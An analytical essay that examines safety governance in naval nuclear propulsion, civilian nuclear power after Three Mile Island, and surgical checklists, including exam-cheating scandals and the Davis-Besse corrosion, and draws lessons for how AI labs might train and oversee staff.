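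He backed the doctrine with constant checking. About forty people reported directly to him, several times the usual number. Captains and factory staff had to write to him regularly about their problems, in plain English and without going through a superior. According to Yang, he took home carbon copies of everything his teams wrote each day, including drafts, and expected his officers to know at least as much about their own shops as he did. He wanted an independent review of all work, written records of decisions, and staff who could argue the opposing case. He also warned against hoping that a project would work out because one had already spent years on it, and said he had recommended that Congress end a project it had funded largely on his word.

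DVIDS quotes Rickover telling Diane Sawyer of *60 Minutes* that he had prohibited the book of Navy regulations in his office and had told someone who brought in a copy to get out and burn it. His headquarters had no formal job descriptions or organisation charts. Yet he insisted on strict compliance with detailed written procedures at the reactor, and his examiners enforced it.

Rickover seems to have judged a rule by whether it accurately reflected how the machine worked. Engineers who knew the plant wrote the operating manuals and kept updating them with lessons from other ships, and students had to explain the reason for each step. The regulations he discarded covered matters such as saluting and uniforms. In Adler and Borys's terms, his procedures were partly enabling, since operators could see why they worked, but he gave operators little freedom to depart from them. His headquarters,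 where engineers faced problems that no manual covered, ran mostly on informal norms and his temper. An AI lab might likewise need strict procedures for access to an unreleased model and very few for research.

The doctrine was weakest when applied to Rickover himself. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee reviewed the safety of his ships, and Congress controlled his budget, but few people inside the Navy could tell him no. According to Yang, he told his representatives at contractors' sites not to dine with the contractors, or even let their dogs make friends. But in 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built his submarines.

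### How the admiral became an office

Rickover held posts in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission at the same time. The Commission was the civilian agency that then controlled reactor development, and its work later passed to the Department of Energy. He told Congress that the job could not be done with a different person in charge on each side. Holding both posts also gave him leverage. Yang writes that if the Commission refused him something, he could say it was a Navy priority, and he could do the same in reverse. A skilful official can use such an arrangement to avoid answering to either employer.

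Rickover relied on Congress for protection and said the Navy had never supported him as consistently as Congress had. The Navy could not easily remove him until the early 1980s when, by his account, the Secretary of the Navy said he wanted him out within three to six months. Rickover retired at the end of January 1982, aged 82.

On 1 February President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which turned Rickover's personal position into an office. The director of Naval Reactors would keep both posts and serve for eight years, unless the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy jointly shortened or extended the term. The director had to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and was responsible for everything from research and design to the selection, training and assignment of staff. Congress later wrote the order into law.

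Weber thought that charismatic authority had no settled way to pass to a successor, but the government supplied one here by giving the director a fixed eight-year term. Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald each served a full term between 1996 and 2012, and later directors have continued to interview officer candidates themselves. The term is long enough to address Rickover's complaint about officers who move on before anyone can judge their work, and it prevents another director from staying for 33 years, as he did.

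*Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by two naval officers in War on the Rocks, proposes the same design for AI weapons. A single officer would be responsible for adopting AI across the Navy and would control the programme's structure, training and admissions, with additional authority from outside the Navy. The two officers argue that rigid procedures would suit combat AI badly, because switching a system off during a fight is not always the safest choice. Their main worry is that the Navy is adopting AI too slowly. Rickover's office was likewise built to get submarines to sea as well as to prevent accidents.

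### What thousands of reactor-years can show

Rickover testified in 1979 that there had never been an accident involving a naval reactor, nor any release of radioactivity that significantly affected the environment. By then his ships had accumulated over 1,800 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). War on the Rocks reports 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident, and the Department of Energy's count reached 7,600 by the end of 2024.

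A record with no accidents limits how large the risk can plausibly be, though it does not prove that the risk is zero. Suppose that every reactor has the same chance, *p*, of an accident in any year, and that accidents are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

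| Reactor-years without an accident | Upper bound on the yearly risk per reactor | Equivalent to one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 600 reactor-years |
| 6,200 | 0.048% | 2,070 reactor-years |
| 7,600 | 0.039% | 2,530 reactor-years |

The same rule gave a limit of 15% for five AI labs over four years, so the Navy's limit is nearly 400 times lower. But with 97 reactors running, a risk at that limit would still mean about one accident every 26 years somewhere in the fleet. The true rate may be far lower, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

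The calculation also treats all reactor-years as alike. According to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*, the programme has operated 273 reactors with cores of 33 different designs, so a good record with an old design is weaker evidence about a new one. The programme also keeps its own count of incidents, so its record depends on what it counts as one. The claim "without a single radiological incident" is too strong, because the Navy disclosed in 2008 that the submarine USS Houston had leaked traces of radioactivity, possibly for two years. Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that includes Naval Reactors, was more careful in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, calling the record "near flawless" and giving training much of the credit.

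Radiation doses are a better guide to everyday practice than accidents because they can be measured every year. Rickover reported that the total dose to crews and shipyard workers in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear ships had nearly doubled. The dose per ship therefore fell by roughly seven-eighths.

At the rate Rickover's reactors were running in 1979, the fleet would have accumulated about 2,200 reactor-years by the time he retired, so about 70% of its clean record came after he left. His personal presence cannot explain that part, though the people he picked and the habits he taught them may.

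### Reactors, money and the Thresher

Rickover said that every part of the programme depended on all the others, and he did not believe that anyone could single out one cause of its success. He told Congress about an admiral with ailing conventional ships who asked for a copy of one of Rickover's procedures and found that it did not help. Rickover may well have been right, but this makes his philosophy very hard to test, since any failed imitation can be blamed on whatever the imitator left out.

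The design of the reactors is the most serious rival explanation. Naval reactors are small and fairly simple. They stay stable when conditions change, even if no one acts immediately, and their fuel can withstand the shock of battle. In Perrow's terms, the designers reduced both complexity and tight coupling before any operator arrived. Such a plant can also survive bad operators. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. No reactor accident followed, though the Navy removed the captain.

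The Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress for $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors in fiscal 2026, or about $24 million for each reactor in operation. Much of the request was for research, new buildings and cleaning up old sites, and the Navy pays for its ships and crews separately.

The programme also has only one customer, which cannot switch to a cheaper supplier. When people pressed Rickover for lighter ships, he answered that removing 100 tons of radiation shielding would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter but expose its crew to ten times as much radiation. He could refuse without losing a sale, whereas an AI lab that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

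State funding and a single military customer do not by themselves prevent reactor accidents. The Soviet navy had both and suffered several. In 1961 a coolant failure aboard the submarine K-19 killed eight of its crew within weeks, and in 1985 an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 killed ten men. Soviet crews worked with different designs and often hurried construction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. It does suggest that the American programme did something right beyond having government funding.

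The effects of selection are even harder to separate from those of training. Since the programme took strong science graduates and removed those who failed, its operators would probably have done better than average after an ordinary course. Rickover called training at least as important as any other element, but he had no comparison group of equally able officers who went to sea without it.

A record of "no reactor accident" can leave out serious failures, such as the loss of USS Thresher. The submarine sank during a deep-diving test in the Atlantic on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. A Navy court of inquiry thought that a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room and that the spray had shorted electrical equipment, causing the reactor to shut down. Some later analysts doubt that flooding came first. The shutdown protected the reactor but removed the propulsion that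 might have saved the ship by driving it upwards, and ice probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor more quickly.

Rickover was responsible for the reactor on USS Thresher, but not for every pipe joint. Before the submarine sank in 1963, the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found 14% of them below standard. After the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, which requires written proof of the materials, workmanship and testing of every part that keeps the sea out. According to its officials, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in other ways over this period, but there were enough losses before SUBSAFE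 to make the comparison informative. It is clearer evidence for inspection and records than for examinations.

The Thresher and the Scorpion both had nuclear reactors. If we count losses of nuclear-powered ships, the record is two in 7,600 reactor-years, and the upper bound on the rate rises from one in 2,530 reactor-years to about one in 1,200.

### When the examinations failed

Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote to thank Rickover for his testimony and said he found the section on operator training especially helpful (Hendrie, 1979). Civilian plants soon overhauled their own operator training. But supervisors can learn something from an examination only if people take it honestly, and three scandals between 2010 and 2014 showed how people can start cheating.

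In 2010 the Navy found that sailors aboard the submarine USS Memphis had been cheating on their nuclear qualification tests. Its investigators reported that sailors received answers by email beforehand, took tests unsupervised and openly asked officers for the answer key. The Navy relieved the captain and disciplined about a tenth of the crew. Former submariners told the Associated Press that this was an extreme case of shortcuts they had seen elsewhere.

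In February 2014 a sailor at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, told his superiors that someone had offered him the answers to a qualification examination for engineering watch supervisors, the senior enlisted sailors who oversee a reactor's operation. Investigators found that a cheating ring had operated among the site's instructors for at least seven years. They investigated 78 sailors and cleared 32. The Navy moved to expel 34, gave lesser punishments to two and kept ten under criminal investigation.

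The absence of reactor accidents at Charleston in those years is weak evidence that the examination hardly mattered. The site had two training reactors, so seven years gives 14 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the accident rate is then about 20% a year for each reactor. A large increase in risk could have gone unnoticed.

The Air Force had a bigger scandal at Malmstrom, a base in Montana whose officers stand ready to launch nuclear missiles. Investigators looking into drug use found that an officer had sent test answers to others by phone. They first identified 34 officers, 17 who had cheated and 17 who had known about it and said nothing. The number under suspicion grew to about 100, roughly half the base's launch officers, although investigators later cleared some.

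When the Air Force retested about 500 missile officers across its three bases, more than 95% passed, which suggests that most did not need to cheat to pass. The pass mark in the monthly tests was 90%, but commanders had come to treat anything short of 100% as a failure and used the scores to decide who advanced. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, concluded after visiting the bases that officers had cheated to get perfect marks. The official inquiry criticised commanders for demanding perfection and micromanaging their crews. A test meant to find gaps in knowledge had become a way of ranking people, so admitting to a gap could damage a career. An AI lab that used a safety examination to decide promotions would invite the same behaviour.

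Officers worked long shifts underground in pairs and depended on one another, and many saw sharing answers as looking after a colleague. The crews were highly cohesive by the definitions used here, and this helped to defeat accountability. All of them had passed a selection process, taken formal training and worked under exceptionally detailed rules. None of the 17 who knew about the answer-sharing reported it, and the Air Force found out because of the drug case.

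The Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom. The colonel in charge of the base's missile wing resigned, although investigators did not accuse him of cheating. The Air Force kept the monthly tests but began marking them pass or fail, so commanders no longer had scores to rank people by.

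## Civil nuclear power after Three Mile Island: licensed operators and accredited training

The operators on duty at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 all held licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that regulates civilian reactors. Their training met the NRC's standards, and candidates from their plant had scored above the national average in its examinations. That morning they misread a fairly ordinary fault, and about half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped.

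President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to find out why the Three Mile Island accident happened. The commission, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

The accident began when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve's electrical control was on, and when it went out, the operators thought the valve had shut.

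As water escaped, steam pushed up the level in the pressuriser, the tank that operators watched to judge how much water the system held. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that would have saved the core.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. It traced their mistake to poor preparation. The simulator they trained on could not reproduce what they faced that morning, and the emergency procedures were confusing. Candidates for an operator's license could fail the exam section on emergency procedures and still pass on their average mark. The commission also thought that the NRC and the industry had come to treat compliance with regulations as if it were safety.

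Another crew had already diagnosed the problem that the Three Mile Island operators missed. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls that the first twenty minutes were virtually identical to those at Three Mile Island. Then he realised what was happening, and his crew stopped the leak. They also had much less heat to remove, because the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power.

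Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox studied the event, and in February 1978 one of them warned in a memo that at full power it could well have damaged the core. He asked the company to tell operators not to cut back the emergency pumps too early. A colleague in another department had a question about the advice that nobody answered, and the instruction had still not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened thirteen months after the memo. Better examinations would not have given operators this knowledge, because the examiners did not have it either.

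### The operator's licence

In 1980 the NRC raised the overall pass mark from 70% to 80% and required at least 70% in each section, which closed the loophole. The process now works as follows:

1. A utility (the company that runs the plant) trains a candidate and certifies to the NRC that the person is ready.
2. The candidate takes a multiple-choice paper, with 75 questions for a reactor operator and 100 for a senior operator, who directs the others. The pass mark is 80%.
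3. NRC examiners watch the candidate and a crew deal with a series of failures on a simulator that copies their own control room. They also test the candidate on tasks around the plant.
4. The licence lasts six years and covers only that plant. To keep it active, the operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, pass an operating test every year and take another written paper at least every two years.

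Rickover distrusted multiple-choice questions and the use of simulators to train beginners. But simulators have the large advantage of letting a crew rehearse a core meltdown. The utility usually drafts the written exam and the NRC only reviews and approves it, a weakness Rickover would have noticed.

The emergency procedures changed at least as much as the examination. The old ones had a chapter for each type of accident, so operators had to diagnose the accident before they could find the right chapter. The new ones start from symptoms, such as temperature, pressure and water level. A crew that does not know a valve is open is still instructed to keep the emergency water flowing until the readings show that the core is safely covered. This is probably the most useful idea here for an AI lab, whose staff will often have to contain a model before they understand what it is doing.

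Only control room operators and their supervisors need a licence, not mechanics, chemists or engineers. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant staff. The NRC responded with a policy statement that relied on the industry's own accreditation. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had wanted binding rules, and the NRC wrote them in 1993. The rules require utilities to analyse each job, work out what staff must learn to do it, teach them that, test them on it and use the results to revise the course. The NRC still accepts the industry's accreditation as evidence that a utility complies.

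### An industry that inspects itself

The body behind that accreditation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after the Kemeny Commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". INPO's 22 members include every company licensed to run a US commercial reactor, and its board is mostly made up of members' chief executives.

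Reactor owners came together because they feared one another's mistakes. William Lee, the utility executive who became INPO's first chairman, said that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (quoted in a newsletter from the industry's lobby group, NEI 1999). He meant this partly in a financial sense, since a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, may require every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at anyone else's plant.

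INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch people work, interview them and compare the plant with standards above the legal minimum. The utility then receives a confidential report and an overall score. These evaluations took place about every 17 months at the time of *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors.

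INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. The NRC requires plants to carry about $1 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident. Jack Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. If he is right, plants effectively have to join INPO, even though membership is formally voluntary.

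| Who acts | Against whom | Strongest penalty | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | A licensed operator | Revoking the licence | Yes |
| NRC | A utility | Fines, or an order to shut the reactor | Yes |
| National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO supports | A utility's training programme | Withdrawing accreditation | Sometimes |
| INPO | A utility | A low score, an appeal to the utility's board, suspension of membership | Rarely |
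| NEIL | A utility | Higher premiums or loss of cover | Rarely |
| A utility | Its own staff | Dismissal | Rarely |

INPO has no legal power over anyone. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO describes steps that begin with a conversation between chief executives, go next to the utility's board and can end in suspension.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how an industry body can help hold executives accountable. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed reforms at the plant, but early in 1988 the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote to the company that the problem lay in its corporate management. Within weeks Philadelphia Electric's president had resigned and its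 chairman had announced his early retirement. The NRC could punish the operators and close the reactor. INPO had the authority of every other utility in the country behind it when telling a board that its executives were the problem.

The drawback of this arrangement is secrecy. GAO found that NRC inspectors were required to read INPO's evaluations but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. Over two years, the NRC issued about 180 safety notices and decided against publishing about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry. The public never saw INPO's warnings. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten the previous year to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work, but GAO found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections.

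### What improved, and what might explain it

In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns (scrams) a year. The average had fallen below two by the early 1990s and has been below one since about 2000. Events that the NRC classed as significant fell from nearly one per reactor in 1988 to fewer than one per ten reactors a decade later. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980. At the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum, according to INPO's account in the NRC's report.

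Progress has since become harder. INPO reports that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows. It also reports that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving serious equipment and operating failures from 2021 levels.

Training is one plausible cause of the long improvement, since utilities built their accredited programmes during the 1980s, when scrams fell fastest. But every US plant adopted the new training at about the same time, which leaves no untrained group for comparison, and other things changed too:

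- Engineers replaced unreliable controls, especially those for feedwater, and removed settings that shut reactors down unnecessarily.
- About 40 reactors started up during the 1980s. New plants have more faults in their first years, so averages would have improved as these plants matured. Ageing later brought problems of its own, such as corrosion.
- Several troubled plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the average of those that remained.
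- INPO and the NRC both tracked scrams, so managers had a reason to reduce that particular number.

Comparing scrams caused by human error with those caused by equipment failure would help a little in isolating the effect of training, but a redesigned control panel can also prevent human errors.

Serious accidents provide even less evidence, because the US fleet has had only one large core melt. It had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and has since run for about 4,700 without another. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the chance that the one accident in those 5,200 reactor-years fell in the first 500 would be 500/5,200, or about 10%, which is too high to rule out coincidence. The scrams and significant events are better evidence that plants improved, because there were thousands of them.

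### What happened when the owners changed

Economic incentives are easier to study because they changed at some plants and not at others. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

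Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing plants that were sold with plants that stayed under price regulation. Her measures included fires, serious violations of NRC rules, workers' radiation doses and unplanned events that could start an accident. She used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the regulated plants from the change at the sold plants. For example, if incidents fell from four a year to two at the sold plants and from four to three at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer incident a year, because the rest of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

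She found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants generated more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), she concludes more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved. She argues that managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding incidents because a reactor that is shut down earns nothing, whereas a price-regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers.

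Both groups in the study had the same kinds of licence, accredited training and INPO inspection, yet ownership still seems to have made a difference. This supports looking beyond a lab's rules to explain its behaviour, but it does not support the assumption that commercial pressure always makes safety worse.

The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. States' decisions about their electricity markets largely determined which plants were sold, so owners did not simply sell their worst ones, but states differ in other ways. Several buyers already ran many reactors, and their experience may have helped more than the profit motive did. The measures also cover fairly frequent problems, and owners may have less incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe because the law limits what they would have to pay. Hausman noted that the fleet was ageing and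 that some plants might struggle to stay profitable, which could change how their owners behave.

An AI lab would gain in the same way only if its safety failures stopped its income. A reactor fault often forces a shutdown, but a company can keep selling a model with a known flaw.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

By 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had licensed operators, accredited training, resident NRC inspectors and regular visits from INPO, and the NRC regarded it as a good performer. On 5 March that year, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel found a hole beside it by chance. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to a summary of the NRC's investigation, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. A thin stainless steel lier, not designed for the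 purpose, was holding back the reactor's pressure. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition over the previous year had created about a six-in-a-thousand chance of core damage.

The corrosion had gone on for years, with many visible signs. Staff saw deposits of boric acid on the vessel head during refuelling in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and in 2000 they restarted the reactor without removing them all. Rust-coloured particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, so workers changed the filters more often. Managers repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect. The leak stayed below the limit in the plant's licence, so it did not force a shutdown. Staff adapted to each symptom, which closely resembles Vaughan's account of the space shuttle's seals.

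According to the NRC's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993, and the NRC agreed, that severe corrosion was unlikely because plants would notice a leaking nozzle first. That conclusion depended on staff cleaning the vessel head and inspecting it properly. Davis-Besse had a written programme for finding and removing boric acid, but its staff did not fully carry it out.

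Operator licensing could hardly have caught the corrosion, because the examination tests whether someone can run a reactor from the control room, and the corrosion was under insulation on top of the reactor vessel. The engineers who saw the deposits did not need a licence, and their training had not taught them to treat the rust as an emergency.

An earlier failure at Davis-Besse had exposed a similar weakness in NRC inspections. In 1985 the plant lost its feedwater supply after a series of equipment failures and operator errors. According to GAO, an NRC team had inspected the plant's management controls the summer before without detecting the danger. The NRC then began inspecting selected safety systems in depth, from design to testing, which finds more problems but only in the systems selected.

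The regulator also gave way under pressure. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

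In a confidential report leaked to the New York Times, INPO blamed FirstEnergy for putting production ahead of safety and warned utilities that the problem could be wider, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The diagnosis was frank, but it came eight months after the discovery of damage that INPO's own evaluations had not prevented.

The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The NRC fined it $5.45 million, and the company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the agency. Juries convicted an engineering manager and a systems engineer of misleading the NRC, but prosecutors charged no senior executive. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers accepted 49, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC was not satisfied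 that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems until 2009, after NRC staff had reviewed 20 outside assessments.

### The defenders' reply

INPO's supporters point first to the industry's safety record. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) that radiation from a US commercial plant had injured no member of the public in more than 50 years. On this view, Davis-Besse was a near miss in a system with several layers of protection, the last of which held. That is true, but the last layer was a liner, and it held by luck.

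They also have a serious argument for secrecy. INPO officials told GAO that people would speak less openly if their words might appear in a newspaper, and that utilities under public criticism would do only what the law required. INPO must still make sure the NRC knows if it learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it. Devanney adds that INPO's inspectors were experienced operators who knew where to look. After Davis-Besse, INPO wrote a set of principles for safety culture, which gave its teams something to check beyond equipment and qualifications.

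Some evidence suggests that checking safety culture is worthwhile. In a 2014 study, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes, who worked at the NRC and INPO, analysed a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 US nuclear sites. Sites whose staff described a stronger safety culture tended to do better on several measures of safety performance. The study cannot show which came first, since people at a plant that runs well may rate its culture more highly for that reason.

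Another reason AI labs would find INPO hard to copy is that most utilities had a local monopoly when it began and lost nothing by teaching one another. INPO forbids members to use what they learn from it for competitive advantage. It survived when competition came to the electricity market, but by then it was 20 years old and the insurer depended on its reports. AI labs would have to start such a body while competing for the same customers and staff.

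Outsiders still cannot check INPO's central claim, that its evaluations identify dangerous plants before something goes wrong. INPO has more than four decades of evaluations on file. If it released the scores over 20 years old, researchers could see whether low-scoring plants later had more serious events, and what score Davis-Besse had while its reactor head was corroding.

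## Surgical checklists and team training: what the studies measured

Surgery offers better evidence on written procedures than nuclear power does, because patients die after operations often enough for researchers to compare deaths before and after a change. Hospitals have also introduced new procedures at different times, whereas US nuclear plants all changed their training at about the same time. The best-known procedure is the one-page Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008.

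### The three pauses

A team using the checklist stops three times and goes through the items aloud:

1. Before the anaesthetic ("sign in"), at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity and consent, the operation and the place on the body. They check that someone has marked the place, that the device measuring oxygen in the blood works, and whether the patient has allergies or an airway that could cause trouble. If the patient may lose half a litre of blood or more, they make sure that drips and fluids are ready.
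2. Before the first cut ("time out"), everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, place and operation again. The surgeon says which steps are risky, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
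3. Before the patient leaves the room ("sign out"), a nurse confirms the name of the operation for the record, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the label on any tissue sample. The team mentions faulty equipment and discusses what to watch for during recovery.

Surgical staff already know to do most of what is on the checklist, so it mainly protects against forgetting. The introductions are meant to help people speak up, since a nurse who has already spoken to the surgeon once may find it easier to say that something looks wrong.

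### One checklist, three results

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. They counted deaths and complications after operations other than heart surgery, introduced the checklist, and counted again.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist because of these results. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital started using a checklist and the other beginning three months after.

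Neither study had a comparison group. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) included one in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. They drew lots to set the order in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist, three to four weeks apart. In this design, called a stepped wedge, every group eventually gets the checklist, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison for those already using it.

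| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario | 2, in Norway |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |
| 95% range for the change in deaths | 65% to 18% lower | 20% lower to 3% higher | 65% lower to 10% higher |
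| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| 95% range for the change in complications | 45% to 26% lower | 10% lower to 3% higher | 45% to 29% lower |

The ranges for Ontario come from the published odds ratios. Those for the other two studies are rough calculations from the published rates.

The studies' findings on deaths disagree less than they first seem to. Haynes and colleagues reported a fall based on about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, so the true size of the fall is very uncertain. A reduction of just under a fifth lies within all three ranges.

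The results on complications conflict, but the researchers counted complications differently. Haynes and colleagues trained a full-time data collector at each hospital. Norwegian doctors recorded complications, including minor ones, as part of their normal work. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which they accept may have hidden some changes. Differences in counting explain the results on deaths less well, because hospitals rarely fail to record a death.

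Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because about 61% of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could easily be chance.

### Coaching, box-ticking and falling death rates

Each of the eight hospitals in the first study had a local doctor in charge of the project and managers who supported it. The researchers told each hospital where its care was weak, sent a training video and visited in person. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special programme or education, but the ministry did not require team training. More than a third of the hospitals started in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began.

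Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted such self-reported figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist. Results from other hospitals support his doubt. Norwegian teams completed all three parts of the checklist in 73% of operations during the trial, and Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the figure was 39% after the checklist became compulsory.

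At that Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist. But a team may skip items because a patient is bleeding to death. Completed checklists would then be more common in easier cases, where patients would have done better anyway, so the result doesn't by itself show that using the checklist properly prevents deaths.

Blaming Ontario's result on poor use also makes the claim that checklists work hard to refute, as Rickover's philosophy was. The Ontario study is probably the most relevant of the three for a government considering making a procedure compulsory, because a mandate leads to some poor use.

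Results from one of the poorer hospitals in the first study give some clues about how the checklist worked. Before the checklist, the hospital gave antibiotics at the right time to only 30% of the patients who needed them. Afterward, this rose to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Excluding that hospital, the overall complication rate fell from about 10% to 7%.

Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic steps, and another hospital, in a rich country, carried out all six in 94% of operations both before and after it introduced the checklist. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new briefings may have helped, or the drop may have been chance. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew that researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found similar improvements whether or not a data collector was in the operating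 room, but the staff presumably still knew that their hospital was in a study.

In a before-and-after study, improvements that were already under way can also look like effects of the new procedure. In the US hospitals described below that had not yet received team training, deaths fell by about 7% in a year. The midpoints of Ontario's two periods were nine months apart, so the same trend would have lowered the death rate by about 5%, from 0.71% to 0.67%. That would explain more than half of the small fall in Ontario, but very little of the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

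Norway's trial deals with this problem best, but it has its own weaknesses. It randomised only five groups, and orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% after it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the type of surgery and still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist. However, this analysis left out the 820 operations in which teams used the list only partly or not at all. It also treated each operation as independent, although patients in the same specialty share surgeons and wards, so the published ranges are too narrow.

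Later reviews have not settled whether checklists reduce deaths and complications. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Their estimates of the reduction ranged from 23% to 25% for deaths and from 27% to 44% for complications. He rated confidence in all three as "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and checked for unpublished studies that found no benefit. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. If the meta-analyses share these faults, their agreement adds little support.

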